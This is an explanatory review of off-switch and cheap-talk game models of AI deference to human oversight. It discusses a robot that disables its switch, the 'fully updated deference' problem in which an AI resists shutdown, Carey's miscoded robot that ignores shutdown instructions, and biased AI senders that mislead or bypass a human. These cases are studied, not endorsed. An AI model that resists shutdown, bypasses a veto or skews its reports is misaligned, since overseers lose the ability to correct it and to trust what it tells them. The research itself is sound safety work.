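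Booking without asking is also better for Alice if Rob's probabilities are right. Neth considers this objection and replies that the model was meant to keep us safe without our having to specify the robot's goals correctly. If the robot's deference depends on its prior beliefs about our preferences, we have to specify those beliefs correctly instead, which may be just as hard. Another objection is that such failures might be rare. Neth answers that a single one could be irreversible, and that we have no good reason to expect them to be extremely rare, since people often send misleading signals.

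He also argues that an AI might not value learning at all. The theorem that free information never hurts assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse free information for fear of being misled. An agent may also refuse it because it doubts its own updating, and exact Bayesian updating is often computationally infeasible.

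This argument has little force against the original game. If the human never errs and her decision takes effect automatically, waiting is at least as good as acting or switching off for every value of U, not just on average. The robot doesn't need to update its beliefs, or even maximise expected utility, to see that. But this no longer holds with any positive bonus. When U lies between −β and 0, the robot would do better by acting, so it has to weigh those cases against the ones where acting is worse, and its attitude to risk matters again.

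A human can also look error-prone without making any mistakes. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a training process that forces a person to choose between options she cannot compare. She may choose differently on different occasions. A robot that assumes she can always compare the options will mistake this inconsistency for error, which weakens its reason to wait. Letting her say that she has no preference would avoid the problem.

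With more than one robot, human error can make a robot defer more often. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, study two robots that can each either act or ask for supervision. When the robots are unsure which of two simple common-payoff games they are playing, both ask for supervision over certain ranges of uncertainty and human reliability. When one of the possible games resembles rock-paper-scissors, so that each robot's best move depends on the other's, a robot in some regions asks more often as the human becomes less reliable.

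### The robot that has learned everything it can

In the original game, the robot can learn about U only by letting the human decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this as an important limitation, since a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats the human's power to override an agent as a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, lists this assumption among those the off-switch result depends on.

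Suppose the robot could disable the switch and then learn U exactly, with no loss of payoff. An aligned robot would act when U is positive and stop when it is negative, just as the human would, so it would be indifferent between this plan and waiting. A robot with any positive bonus β would strictly prefer to disable the switch, because it could then also act when U lies between −β and 0, so the threshold for β drops to zero.

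However, the human loses very little when β is small, because she loses only in those borderline cases and by less than β in each. If U has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a bonus of 0.1 lowers her payoff by about 0.002 on average. Her loss is roughly proportional to β², much like the b² that a receiver loses when she lets an informed sender choose the action. Her payoff is therefore continuous at zero bonus even though the robot's deference is discontinuous there.

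Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call the general objection "the problem of fully updated deference". An AI that is uncertain about human preferences has a reason to defer to us only while it can still learn from us. It can also predict that it will eventually learn all it can, so it may resist shutdown now to act on its final conclusions later. If its way of learning leads it to the wrong conclusions, its uncertainty will not have made it easier to correct.

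Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that will fill the universe with office supplies and is unsure only which kind and colour humans prefer. It also records an exchange between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell argues that the AI always does at least as well by announcing its plan and waiting, unless it is certain what the human will decide. He adds that the office-supplies AI must have started with a prior that gave zero probability to what people want. Yudkowsky replies that an AI stops learning when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks that any learning rule we currently know how to write down would end far from human values.

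Russell also argues that even if the prior excludes the true utility function, an AI that maximises one only 0.1% different would still give people at least 99.9% of the achievable value. Whether this holds depends on what "0.1% different" means. If the two utility functions differ by at most δ in every outcome, maximising the wrong one loses at most 2δ, by the same reasoning as before. If they agree in 99.9% of outcomes but differ greatly in the rest, there is no such guarantee, and a powerful maximiser may pick one of the exceptions because it scores highly under the AI's own utility function. A small action bonus is a difference of the first kind, whereas Yudkowsky worries about misalignment that is large where it matters. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two disagree about whether the AI could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of human preferences.

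### Small misalignment and wrong beliefs

A robot that is both slightly misaligned and overconfident can do harm in situations where a robot with only one of these faults would not. Suppose U has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. A robot that knows this and has a bonus of 0.06 waits, because the bonus is below the threshold of 0.53. An aligned robot that wrongly believes the standard deviation is 0.25 also waits, because it still loses nothing by waiting. But a robot with both the bonus and the wrong belief acts at once, because its belief lowers the threshold to 0.056. It estimates that the human loses about 0.000002, but she actually loses 0.083.

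Carey's main example involves a much larger error. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot counts the −50 as +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human recommends and ignores instructions to shut down. Her expected payoff is negative no matter which strategy she uses. The mistake is only one wrong sign in the code, but it changes the payoff by 104, far more than the threshold for small bonuses covers.

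The robot doesn't know that its reward function is wrong, so it treats the human's objections as noise. Carey notes that the theorems about deference assume the robot has correct beliefs about her reward, and that a shutdown button is most useful when such assumptions fail. Programming the robot to obey the button restores a positive expected payoff of 0.9, as long as the robot can't avoid the situations where the button works. If it can avoid them, it will, to keep the +54 it mistakenly expects.

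Carey suggests a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system. The robot should have no incentive to remove or damage the module, and some small incentive to keep it. The small incentive gives the robot a strict preference for keeping the module, so a trivial gain cannot lead the robot to remove it. Benavoli and colleagues go further and propose giving a shutdown instruction absolute priority over every other goal. No finite action bonus could then outweigh the instruction, provided that the training that produced the bonus still got this priority right.

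## Deference to a human who depends on the AI's reports

A human who knows what an action is worth to her can use her veto well even if the AI tells her nothing. If she depends on the AI's reports, an AI with a small action bonus might mislead her as well as bypass her. In the simplest such game, the AI does neither if the bonus is below a definite threshold. But that game has only four possible situations and a yes-or-no decision. When the AI reports on something that varies continuously and the human has to choose an amount, any bias makes exact reports impossible. In that case, if she is sure the bias is small, she does better to hand over the decision than to ask for advice.

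### The partially observable off-switch game

In the game that Garber and colleagues study, chance picks a state, and the human and the AI each make an observation that depends on it. They then have the same moves as in the original off-switch game. Both players get the same payoff, which depends on whether the action goes ahead and can also depend on the state.

The easy cases are those in which one player knows everything relevant that the other knows, even if neither knows the full state. If the AI's observation adds nothing to the human's, there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI always waits. The original off-switch game is an example, because the human knows U and the AI knows nothing that she doesn't. If the human's observation adds nothing to the AI's, there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI never waits.

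Garber and colleagues' File Deletion Game falls between these cases. A human runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her AI assistant has some code for deleting her files. Only the assistant knows whether this is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. The payoff is 0 if the code is not run. If it is run, the payoffs are:

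| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose first that the players can't exchange messages and that the AI always waits. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the human blocks it. On version 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so she allows it. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. This gains the +3 that she would have blocked and raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. No other pair of policies does as well, so under the best plan the AI bypasses a perfectly rational human whose payoffs it shares when the code is legacy.

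Now suppose the AI can say "legacy" or "modern" before it moves. It can report the code truthfully and always wait, and the human can then allow only code that suits her version. The expected payoff is then (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the most any pair could earn. This illustrates Garber and colleagues' general result about an AI that can report everything it has observed.

Conversely, if the human can report everything she has observed, some optimal pair has the AI never wait. In the File Deletion Game, she could tell the AI her version, and it could then run compatible code without asking, again for a payoff of 2. When each side can tell the other everything, constant deference is therefore optimal, but so is never waiting, and the shared payoff gives no reason to prefer deference.

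### Why more communication can mean less waiting

Garber and colleagues show that the AI can wait less often in the best pair of strategies when the human learns more, or when the AI can tell her more. In a variant of the File Deletion Game with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the human at first sees only the first digit of her version number. The best pair then has the AI always wait, for a payoff of 1. When she sees the full number, the best payoff rises to 4/3, but the AI now runs one of the two types of code without asking. Her extra information lets the players avoid all the worst outcomes while running the code in more of the good cases, but only if the AI sometimes acts without asking.

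Limited messages can have the same effect. Suppose that the AI sees A, B or C, the human sees a number from 1 to 4, and all twelve combinations are equally likely. The action has these payoffs:

| Human sees | AI sees A | AI sees B | AI sees C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the AI has only one message, it can't tell her anything. The best pair has it always wait, and she allows the action only when she sees 4. The payoffs then total 30 over the twelve combinations. With two messages, the AI can tell her whether it has seen A or B, where a mistake costs 10. It acts without asking when it sees C, where a mistake costs only 1, and the total rises to 39.5. With three messages it can report everything and always wait, for a total of 41.5. So a second message stops the AI from waiting in a third of cases, and a third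 message restores full deference. (This adapts an example by Garber and colleagues, which has a payoff of 1 in place of 1.5. With 1, a pair in which the AI always waits ties for best.)

Removing the human's ability to send messages can also make the AI wait less. In another of their examples, an AI that receives no messages from her waits after only one of its five possible observations. If she can send a single bit, the AI can learn when waiting is worthwhile, and it then sometimes waits after two of the other observations as well.

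Extra messages never lower the payoff of the best pair, so none of this harms the players if the shared payoff captures everything the human cares about. Garber and colleagues point out that it may not. If it leaves something out, she may want the AI to wait even when acting alone would give a higher shared payoff.

### Worse equilibria with the same payoffs

These results describe optimal policy pairs, so they exclude bad equilibria by assumption. The File Deletion Game has bad equilibria even when the players' payoffs are identical and sending messages does not reduce them.

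Suppose the human ignores whatever the AI says, blocks the code on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. With legacy code, the AI earns 1 on average by running it and −1/2 by waiting, so it runs the code. With modern code, it earns 0 by running it and 5/2 by waiting, so it waits. When the AI waits, the human can infer that the code is modern, so she has no use for a message. The 7/4 outcome is therefore still an equilibrium, although a payoff of 2 is available.

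An even worse equilibrium arises if she takes waiting to mean that the code is legacy. She then allows the code on version 1.0 and blocks it on version 2.0. The AI waits when the code is legacy, because waiting earns 3/2 instead of 1. It doesn't wait when the code is modern, because waiting would earn −5/2. So her interpretation is correct, and the expected payoff is 3/4.

The 7/4 outcome can arise with an ordinary human. Garber and colleagues also model a human who decides from her own observation alone, without inferring anything from what the AI does. In the File Deletion Game, she blocks on version 1.0 and allows on version 2.0, so the AI's best response leads to 7/4. They cite experiments in which people who couldn't coordinate beforehand reasoned only a step or two ahead about each other. This human's choices are also easy to compute, whereas they prove that finding an optimal pair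 of strategies is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for large games.

An AI that shares this human's payoffs may even gain by keeping her less informed. In one example, she sees which of three situations she is in and allows the action in only one of them, for an expected payoff of 1/3. If she can tell only whether she is in the worst situation, she allows the action in the other two. The AI, which has its own information, then switches itself off when the action would do harm, and the expected payoff rises to 1/2.

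Repeated play may correct some of this inattention. In Tong's warehouse example, the operator puts the chance of danger at 0.3. If she put it above about 0.34, she would stop the retrieval whenever the robot asked her to. A retrieval from a failing rack drops or topples something 90% of the time, and a sound rack never causes either, so one accident is enough to raise her estimate past that threshold. One ignored request can do the same if the robot asks only when it has found a hazard and she has understood this by the next round. Making that first request still reduces the robot's payoff, and she still lets the dangerous retrieval go ahead.

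### The File Deletion Game with an action bonus

Suppose the AI also receives an action bonus β whenever the code runs, while the human's payoffs stay the same. In the full-report pair, the AI reports the code truthfully and always waits. With legacy code, waiting earns the AI (3 + β)/2, because the human allows the code only on version 1.0, which is half the time. Running the code at once earns 1 + β, and switching off earns 0, so waiting is best for the AI if β is between −3 and 1. With modern code, waiting is best if β is between −5 and 5, which adds no further restriction.

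In the 7/4 pair, the AI earns 1 + β by running legacy code, which is better than switching off if β is above −1. With modern code, it earns (5 + β)/2 by waiting and β by running the code, so it waits if β is below 5. The same method gives the range of β for the worst of the three equilibria.

| Strategy pair | Human's payoff | Equilibrium for β between |
|---|---|---|
| AI reports the code and always waits | 2 | −3 and 1 |
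| AI waits only with modern code, human ignores messages | 7/4 | −1 and 5 |
| AI waits only with legacy code, human ignores messages | 3/4 | −3 and 1 |

A small bonus therefore doesn't lower the human's payoff in her best equilibrium. That payoff stays at 2 until β reaches 1, then falls to 7/4 and stays there until β reaches 5. Beyond that, the AI runs everything and she gets 1/2. But the bad equilibria also remain under a small bonus, so a small misalignment neither creates nor removes the risk of ending up in one.

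As its bonus grows, the AI wants to bypass the human before it has any reason to lie. Because the two versions are equally likely, reporting legacy code as modern wouldn't get the code allowed more often. The human would wrongly allow it on version 2.0 instead of 1.0. An AI that couldn't bypass the switch would therefore report honestly however large its positive bonus. If version 2.0 had a probability of 3/4, the same AI would report legacy code as modern once its bonus exceeded 3.

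With a bonus, the AI and the human no longer have a single shared payoff to maximise. The AI's expected payoff, including the bonus, is 2 + β/2 under the full-report pair and 7/4 + 3β/4 under the 7/4 pair. Both players therefore still prefer the full-report pair when β is positive but below 1. Once β exceeds 1, the AI prefers the 7/4 pair, while the human still prefers the full-report pair.

### A few states or a continuum

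In the File Deletion Game, as with the gardener who counts in whole sacks, every possible deviation is too large to be worth making for a small bonus. When reports are on an evenly spaced scale, this protection disappears as the scale becomes finer.

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, use a version of the Crawford–Sobel model with K evenly spaced states from 0 to 1 and quadratic losses. Neighbouring states are 1/(K − 1) apart. If the receiver believes every report, an honest sender gets an action that is b below the sender's ideal. Reporting the next state up gives an action that is 1/(K − 1) − b above it. Honesty is at least as good when

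b ≤ 1/(2(K − 1)),

which is half the distance between neighbouring states. Larger lies overshoot by more, so this condition is enough for honest reporting to be an equilibrium. With 11 states the largest permissible bias is 0.05, and with 1,001 states it is 0.0005.

Crossing the threshold can destroy a lot of information at once. Suppose a gardener measures how much compost the beds need, in whole kilograms from 0 to 90. A gardener who wants 400 grams extra can report all 91 amounts honestly. With a bias of 600 grams, some amounts must share a report. If the gardener always gives the same report for the same amount, the gardener's indifference condition requires each group of amounts to contain at least one more than the group below. At most 13 groups fit, containing 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 13 amounts. The highest report covers everything from 78 to 90 kilograms. The owner's typical error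 jumps from zero to about 2.7 kilograms.

Whether honest reporting survives a small bias therefore depends on which limit one takes first:

- If the scale stays fixed while the bias shrinks, the bias eventually falls below the threshold. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium at every smaller bias.
- If the bias stays fixed while the scale becomes finer, honest reporting fails once there are more than 1 + 1/(2b) states. On a continuum it fails for every positive bias, so reducing the bias afterwards never restores it.

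When the scale and the bias change together, the outcome depends on whether b(K − 1) stays below one half. The order of the limits matters less for the receiver's payoff in her best equilibrium, because her loss goes to zero either way. On a fixed scale, the loss reaches exactly zero while the bias is still positive, whereas on a continuum it is about b/3.

The File Deletion Game is a poor guide when an AI reports a cost estimate or a probability of failure, because those reports use a much finer scale than the two-way choice between legacy and modern code.

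### Handing over the decision

When reports have to be coarse, the human could instead let the AI decide. In the uniform–quadratic model, her expected loss is b² if she does this and, for small b, about b/3 if she decides using the AI's reports. The table compares letting the AI decide with her best equilibrium.

| Bias b | Loss from handing over | Loss from listening |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
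| 0.1 | 0.0100 | 0.0308 |
| 0.2 | 0.0400 | 0.0608 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0833 |

The receiver does better to hand over the decision than to rely on messages whenever informative talk is possible, which requires b to be below 1/4. The loss from handing over is b², and with two or more cells the term b²(N² − 1)/3 in the loss formula for talk is already at least that large. Between 1/4 and about 0.29, the receiver learns nothing from messages but still does better to hand over than to guess. Adding a mediator doesn't reverse the comparison when b is below 1/4, because Goltsman and colleagues' lower bound on the loss from mediated talk, b(1 − b)/3, exceeds b² in that range.

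Dessein found that delegation is better for the principal when the conflict is small, and that keeping a veto typically lowers the principal's expected payoff unless the conflict is extreme. An off switch is a kind of veto, so this looks like an argument for giving up the switch once an AI is nearly aligned.

But the veto result depends on the setting. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) cites a model by Marino in which a veto can beat full delegation even when the agent's bias is small, because the veto discourages the agent from proposing some low-quality projects. It also cites Mylovanov, who shows that a principal can reach her best outcome with a veto if she chooses the right default for rejected proposals.

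### When the decision is yes or no

Garfagnini and colleagues' own model is closer to an off switch, because the principal either accepts a project or rejects it. She needs only a yes or no from the agent, so coarse reports need not make her decision worse. They show that when the principal has no information of her own, listening to the agent and delegating the decision lead to the same outcome if the bias is small. If the bias is too large for informative advice, she does better by deciding herself.

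Suppose a project is equally likely to be good or bad. Accepting it is worth 1 to the principal if it is good and −2 if it is bad, and rejecting it is worth 0. The agent sees a signal s between 0 and 1, with density 2s if the project is good and 2(1 − s) if it is bad. A principal who could see the signal would accept when it was above 2/3. The agent gets an extra b if a good project is accepted, so it recommends accepting when the signal is above 2/(3 + b).

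With b = 0.1, the agent's cutoff is 0.645. Following the advice lowers the principal's expected payoff from 0.1667 to 0.1660, which is exactly what delegation would do. For small b the loss is proportional to b², as in Dessein's case for delegation, but here she keeps the decision. She goes on following the advice until b reaches 3, three times what a good project is worth to her. Beyond that she rejects everything, whereas delegation would give her a negative payoff. (Babbling is an equilibrium here too.)

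If the principal has a signal of her own, listening is strictly better than delegating after she has seen it. She can follow the agent's advice when her evidence is inconclusive and overrule it when her evidence is strong. Listening is also better than a rule under which the project goes ahead only if both she and the agent vote for it. An AI works under such a rule if it can only propose or decline and a human can only allow or block its proposals. The agent votes less cautiously under this rule because its vote in favour matters only when the principal's evidence is also favourable.

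If the AI's bias is small, a human who listens to its reports loses nothing by keeping her veto over whether an action goes ahead. Dessein's comparison applies when she must choose how much of something to do and the AI knows the right amount better than she does.

### When the bias might be large

The case for handing over control also assumes that the human knows the AI's bias is small. An off switch protects her if she is wrong. In *Communication Breakdown*, Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) add uncertainty about the expert's bias to Crawford and Sobel's model. They find that the decision maker may then prefer to keep control and ask for advice, contrary to Dessein's result.

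If the receiver delegates, her expected loss is the average of b², the square of the sender's bias, which a rare large bias can dominate. Suppose the bias is 0.01 with probability 99% and 1 with probability 1%. Delegating then gives an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 0.0101. If the receiver instead keeps the decision and responds to reports as in the seven-cell equilibrium, a sender with a bias of 1 always sends the highest message. She then chooses 0.869 whatever the state, and loses 0.219 on average in those cases. Her overall expected loss is only about 0.0055, and she could reduce it further by discounting the highest message.

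With these numbers, a 0.4% chance of the large bias is enough to make the receiver better off keeping the decision. A sender who controls the action can choose any action it likes, while one who only sends messages is limited to the actions the receiver is willing to take.

*Friend or Foe* considers a more extreme uncertainty, about whether an AI shares a designer's goals or wants the opposite. The designer decides which patients to treat and gains 1 for each patient treated correctly, loses 1 for each treated wrongly, and gets 0 for the rest. The AI advises on which patients need treatment. The designer knows how common the need for treatment is and can reject advice that contradicts this. The designer can also limit the AI's influence by choosing which patient attributes it sees.

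Suppose 30% of patients need treatment, and the designer gives the AI an attribute that picks out only 10% of all patients. The AI can get that 10% treated, but not the other 90%, because the designer knows that too few patients need treatment to treat that many. In the best case, everyone in the 10% needs treatment, and in the worst case, no one does. More generally, an AI with influence over a share q of patients, where q is at most 30%, can bring the designer a payoff between −q and q.

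Let α be the weight the designer puts on the worst case, which can be read as the probability that the AI is misaligned. The designer's expected payoff is (1 − 2α)q, which is highest with q at its maximum if α is below one half and with no influence if α is above one half. The best payoff changes continuously as the chance of misalignment goes to zero, even though a misaligned AI is as hostile as possible. For example, raising α from 0 to 0.01 lowers the best payoff from 0.3 to 0.294.

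A partial limit on the AI's influence can be the best choice when the shares of patients who do and don't need treatment are closer to equal. If 40% need treatment, a misaligned AI with full influence can persuade the designer to treat the other 60% by claiming that two-thirds of them need it, so the payoffs from full influence range from −0.6 to 0.4. If the AI can single out just under 20% of patients, the payoffs range from about −0.2 to 0.2. Full influence is best when α is below one third, the partial limit is best when α is between one third and one half, and ignoring the AI is best when α is above one half.

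## What learning algorithms and language models do at and near zero bias

Algorithms that share a payoff usually learn to communicate, even if they start out babbling. They still communicate when one of them has a bias, and the receiver sometimes learns more than she would in the best equilibrium. However, perfectly aligned learners can stop short of full revelation, and biased learners can keep changing their code forever. Language models that know their bias tend to simply add it to their reports.

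### Languages that evolve between aligned players

In evolutionary models, successful strategies spread through a population without players having to reason about equilibria. Calvano and colleagues cite a 1993 result by Wärneryd that, when players have identical preferences and never randomise, only fully informative equilibria pass a weak test of evolutionary stability.

Babbling fails the test. Suppose every sender uses the same word in every state. Receivers never hear the other words, so their responses to those words can drift by chance without affecting payoffs. Once enough receivers happen to respond to an unused word in a way that suits some state, senders who use it in that state do better than the rest, and babbling breaks down.

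This escape can fail if players randomise. Calvano and colleagues also cite Pawlowitsch, who showed in 2008 that evolution can get stuck at a poor language even when the players' interests coincide. In a small example with three equally likely states and three words, both players get 1 if the receiver identifies the state. Senders use A and B interchangeably for one state, and C for both of the others. Receivers who hear C have to guess, so the average payoff is 2/3.

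Everyone would gain if players used B only for one of the states that now share C. But the few senders who try this are misunderstood, and the few receivers who try it are usually wrong, because most players still use B in the old way. Each change loses on its own, so neither spreads. Evolution therefore gives more support to the assumption that aligned players leave babbling than to the assumption that they reach the best language.

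### Two algorithms learning together

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) have two reinforcement learners play a version of the uniform–quadratic model. The state takes one of six equally likely values (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1), the sender has six messages, and the receiver has eleven actions. Each algorithm keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each option in each situation. It usually picks the option with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others, experimenting less over time. Neither algorithm has access to the other's strategy or conditions its choices on past rounds.

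The experiments covered 101 levels of bias between 0 and 0.5, with 1,000 runs at each. Every run converged, typically within a million rounds, and most reached an equilibrium. In the rest, the players lost at most 0.00085 on average by failing to respond optimally to each other.

When the states are 0.2 apart, full revelation is an equilibrium at every bias up to 0.1, and babbling is the only equilibrium above 0.3. Between 0.1 and 0.3, the learners reach either the best equilibrium or the next best. They seem to reach the less informative one at biases where the sender is nearly indifferent between the two.

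When the bias is below 0.1, the learners do worse than they could, except near zero, where they reveal the state exactly. Their reports become gradually coarser as the bias grows, and at a bias of about 0.05 the learners have reached the equilibrium that is the best available just above 0.1. The sender's incentive conditions show that this equilibrium has one message for state 0, another for 0.2 and 0.4, and a third for 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The receiver's loss is 0.0167, compared with 0.1167 from babbling and zero from full revelation, which is still an equilibrium when the bias is about 0.05.

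The learners' payoffs change gradually near zero bias, but they start to fall at biases well below the level where the incentives would force a loss. At a bias of 0.05, their loss is close to the 0.0159 that the receiver would lose in the best equilibrium if the state varied continuously, though that may be a coincidence. A coarse scale protects honest reporting much less for these learners than for players who are already at the honest equilibrium. Part of the shortfall may come from too little experimentation, since Condorelli and Furlan find that learners who explore for longer end up closer to the best equilibrium.

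The general pattern also holds with three or nine states, and with losses equal to the absolute error or to its fourth power. The exception is that when low states are more likely than high ones, the receiver can be worse off than if she ignored the messages, while the sender is better off. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this, though they suspect it happens because some messages leave the receiver with several equally good actions.

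### How firmly learners hold to full revelation

Learners who start close enough to honest reporting should stay there when the bias is small. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) study learners who repeatedly shift probability towards whatever currently gives the highest payoff. An equilibrium is strict if every deviation makes the deviating player worse off. They prove that, in games with finitely many states, signals and actions, an equilibrium in which the sender uses every signal is locally stable, in a sense they define, exactly when it is strict. Two standard learning methods converge to such a strict equilibrium from any sufficiently close starting point.

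On a grid with equal numbers of states, messages and actions, full revelation is the only equilibrium, apart from relabelling, that can meet this condition, because a coarser code either leaves some message unused or uses two messages interchangeably. Full revelation stays strict, and therefore stable, as long as the bias is below half the distance between neighbouring states. The sender's margin shrinks steadily as the bias grows and reaches zero at that threshold.

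Sahitaj and colleagues also derive a distance within which convergence is certain. For 21 states and zero bias, convergence is certain if the players' choice probabilities differ from the honest ones by less than about 0.00003 in total. This limit falls to about 0.00002 at a bias of 0.01 and to zero at 0.025.

The formula gives a conservative estimate of the region, which may be far larger. In experiments with two types, two signals and two actions, four common learning algorithms also reached strict, fully revealing equilibria from random starting points. But the guarantee doesn't cover learners that begin by experimenting widely, as Condorelli and Furlan's do. Those learners also settle on coarse equilibria that aren't strict, so strictness isn't necessary for play to settle once experimentation dies away.

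### Why aligned learners can stop short of full revelation

Calvano and colleagues simulate a sender that learns by trial and error, like the algorithms above. The receiver always knows the sender's current strategy and responds optimally to it, without trying to influence what the sender learns. The state can take 21 values between 0 and 1. At zero bias, they run the algorithm 1,000 times from a babbling start and 1,000 times from full revelation.

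Babbling always broke down. Suppose that, by chance, the sender uses one message slightly more often in some state. The receiver's response to that message then moves slightly towards that state. This raises the sender's payoff from using the message there, so the sender uses it more, and the receiver's response moves closer still. The message now gives the sender a lower payoff in distant states, so the sender learns to avoid it there.

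The table gives the share of the available surplus that the players obtained, where 0% is the payoff from babbling and 100% is the payoff from full revelation.

| Starting strategy | Lowest run | Median run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 98.0% | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Full revelation | 98.5% | 99.5% | 99.7% |

No run ended at 100%, even among those that began there. The median loss after a babbling start is about 0.0013, which is what the receiver would lose in the best equilibrium of the continuous model with a bias of about 0.004.

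Calvano and colleagues prove that if this sender's strategy settles down at zero bias and the remaining experimentation is rare enough, then states that share a message are neighbours, the middle state has its own message, and adjacent groups differ in size by at most one state. With 21 states, the least informative such code identifies the three middle states exactly and then forms groups of two, three and four towards each end. It achieves 98% of the surplus, the same as the lowest run. On finer grids, even the worst such code comes close to full revelation, with a shortfall roughly proportional to 1/K for K states.

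Experimentation leads the sender away from full revelation. Suppose a gardener with no bias measures what the beds need in steps of 5 kilograms, from 0 to 100, and experiments by giving a random report a tenth of the time. An owner who hears "5" knows the report is probably true but may be random, so she buys 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5 kilograms. If she hears "0", she buys 5. So when the beds need 5 kilograms, the gardener does best by reporting 0.

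In this example, the sender gains from lying once more than about 5% of reports are random. The rate of purely random messages in the simulations is only 0.1%, but the algorithm experiments far more than that early on. It then learns to exaggerate towards both ends of the range, which merges the extreme states into groups. The resulting code remains an equilibrium after experimentation dies down, so the sender can get stuck with it. Random reports act like a bias away from the middle, and the result resembles Dilmé's case of the gardener who exaggerates in both directions and reports most precisely at 50 kilograms.

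If experimentation declines very slowly, the algorithm nearly always reaches full revelation. An aligned learner's final behavior therefore depends on its training schedule as well as its payoff. A study that compared biased learners with perfect revelation, rather than with unbiased learners trained the same way, would attribute to bias some of the loss that experimentation causes.

### Codes that never settle

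Calvano and colleagues prove that a sender that keeps experimenting at a low enough rate does not settle on any equilibrium when the bias exceeds half the distance between neighbouring states. With 21 states, that threshold is 0.025.

The instability comes from unused messages. When a sender in a coarse equilibrium no longer needs some of its messages, it still sends them occasionally at random. A receiver who knows this learns nothing from such a message and responds with 0.5, the average state. That action is almost ideal for a sender whose state is near 0.5 − b, so the sender learns to use the message in those states, and the equilibrium stops being stable. A sender could use every message by spreading each report evenly over several of them, but small differences between those messages then grow until the code changes.

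In the simulations with bias, at b = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the highest states permanently share one or a few messages. Below a cutoff, nearly every state has its own message at any given time, but the sender keeps learning to use a higher state's message. The lowest message gradually falls out of use, so the receiver comes to read it as "about average". The sender then starts using it for a state near the middle, and the process repeats. Calvano and colleagues compare the pattern to an escalator.

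The constant change doesn't harm the receiver, because she always knows the current code. At both biases the two players do considerably better than in the best equilibrium, which at b = 0.1 sorts the 21 states into only three groups, of sizes 1, 7 and 13.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses the Crawford–Sobel model to predict that learning agents with partly conflicting rewards will develop a coarse code whose precision depends on how misaligned their rewards are, and it presents this as a hard limit for every architecture. The limit holds for agents whose play settles into an equilibrium, but not for the cycling sender, whose play never settles.

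Calvano and colleagues simulated no biases between 0 and 0.1, so they don't show how payoffs behave as the bias shrinks to zero. If cycling also beat the best equilibrium at every smaller bias b, the receiver's loss on a fine grid would lie between zero and roughly b/3, so it would shrink to zero with the bias. Stability would still change abruptly, at a threshold that goes to zero as the grid becomes finer.

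Condorelli and Furlan's learners do settle when the bias is in the same range. The most likely reason is that their receiver also learns by trial and error, and that both players eventually stop experimenting. When nobody uses a message, this receiver keeps the response she last learned for it instead of working out that the message carries no information, and that response may give the sender no reason to start using it.

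Cycling therefore seems to require a receiver who follows the sender's strategy closely, and the good payoffs also depend on one. Calvano and colleagues extend their theorems to a receiver who learns, as long as she learns faster than the sender. They conjecture that a slower receiver would do worse, because the sender would keep adjusting to responses she had already abandoned, and communication might collapse into babbling.

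Letting experimentation decline very slowly helps an aligned sender reach full revelation, but eventually makes a biased sender worse off. A designer who can't be sure that the bias is exactly zero may therefore prefer to reduce experimentation faster, even though this would leave an aligned sender slightly short of full revelation.

### Language models that add the bias to the state

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the sender's position and collected 39,569 responses. Each prompt gave the model the state to six decimal places, the sender's bias and the receiver action that was best for the sender, and asked for one short message. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. Some prompts were neutral, some told the model to maximise its own payoff and some stressed honesty, but the wording made almost no difference.

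To measure information, the researchers divided the range of states into 20 equal bins. A score of 1 means the message identifies the bin, and 0 means it gives no information about the bin. The table compares the average scores with those of the most informative equilibrium. It also gives the receiver's loss, which for the models is the median sender loss minus b².

| Bias b | Information, models | Information, equilibrium | Receiver loss, models | Receiver loss, equilibrium |
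|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 | under 0.0001 | 0.0033 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 | under 0.0001 | 0.0132 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 | 0.0011 | 0.0263 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 | 0.0019 | 0.0352 |

(The average scores leave out Llama-3.3-70B, because 16.4% of its messages broke the required format.)

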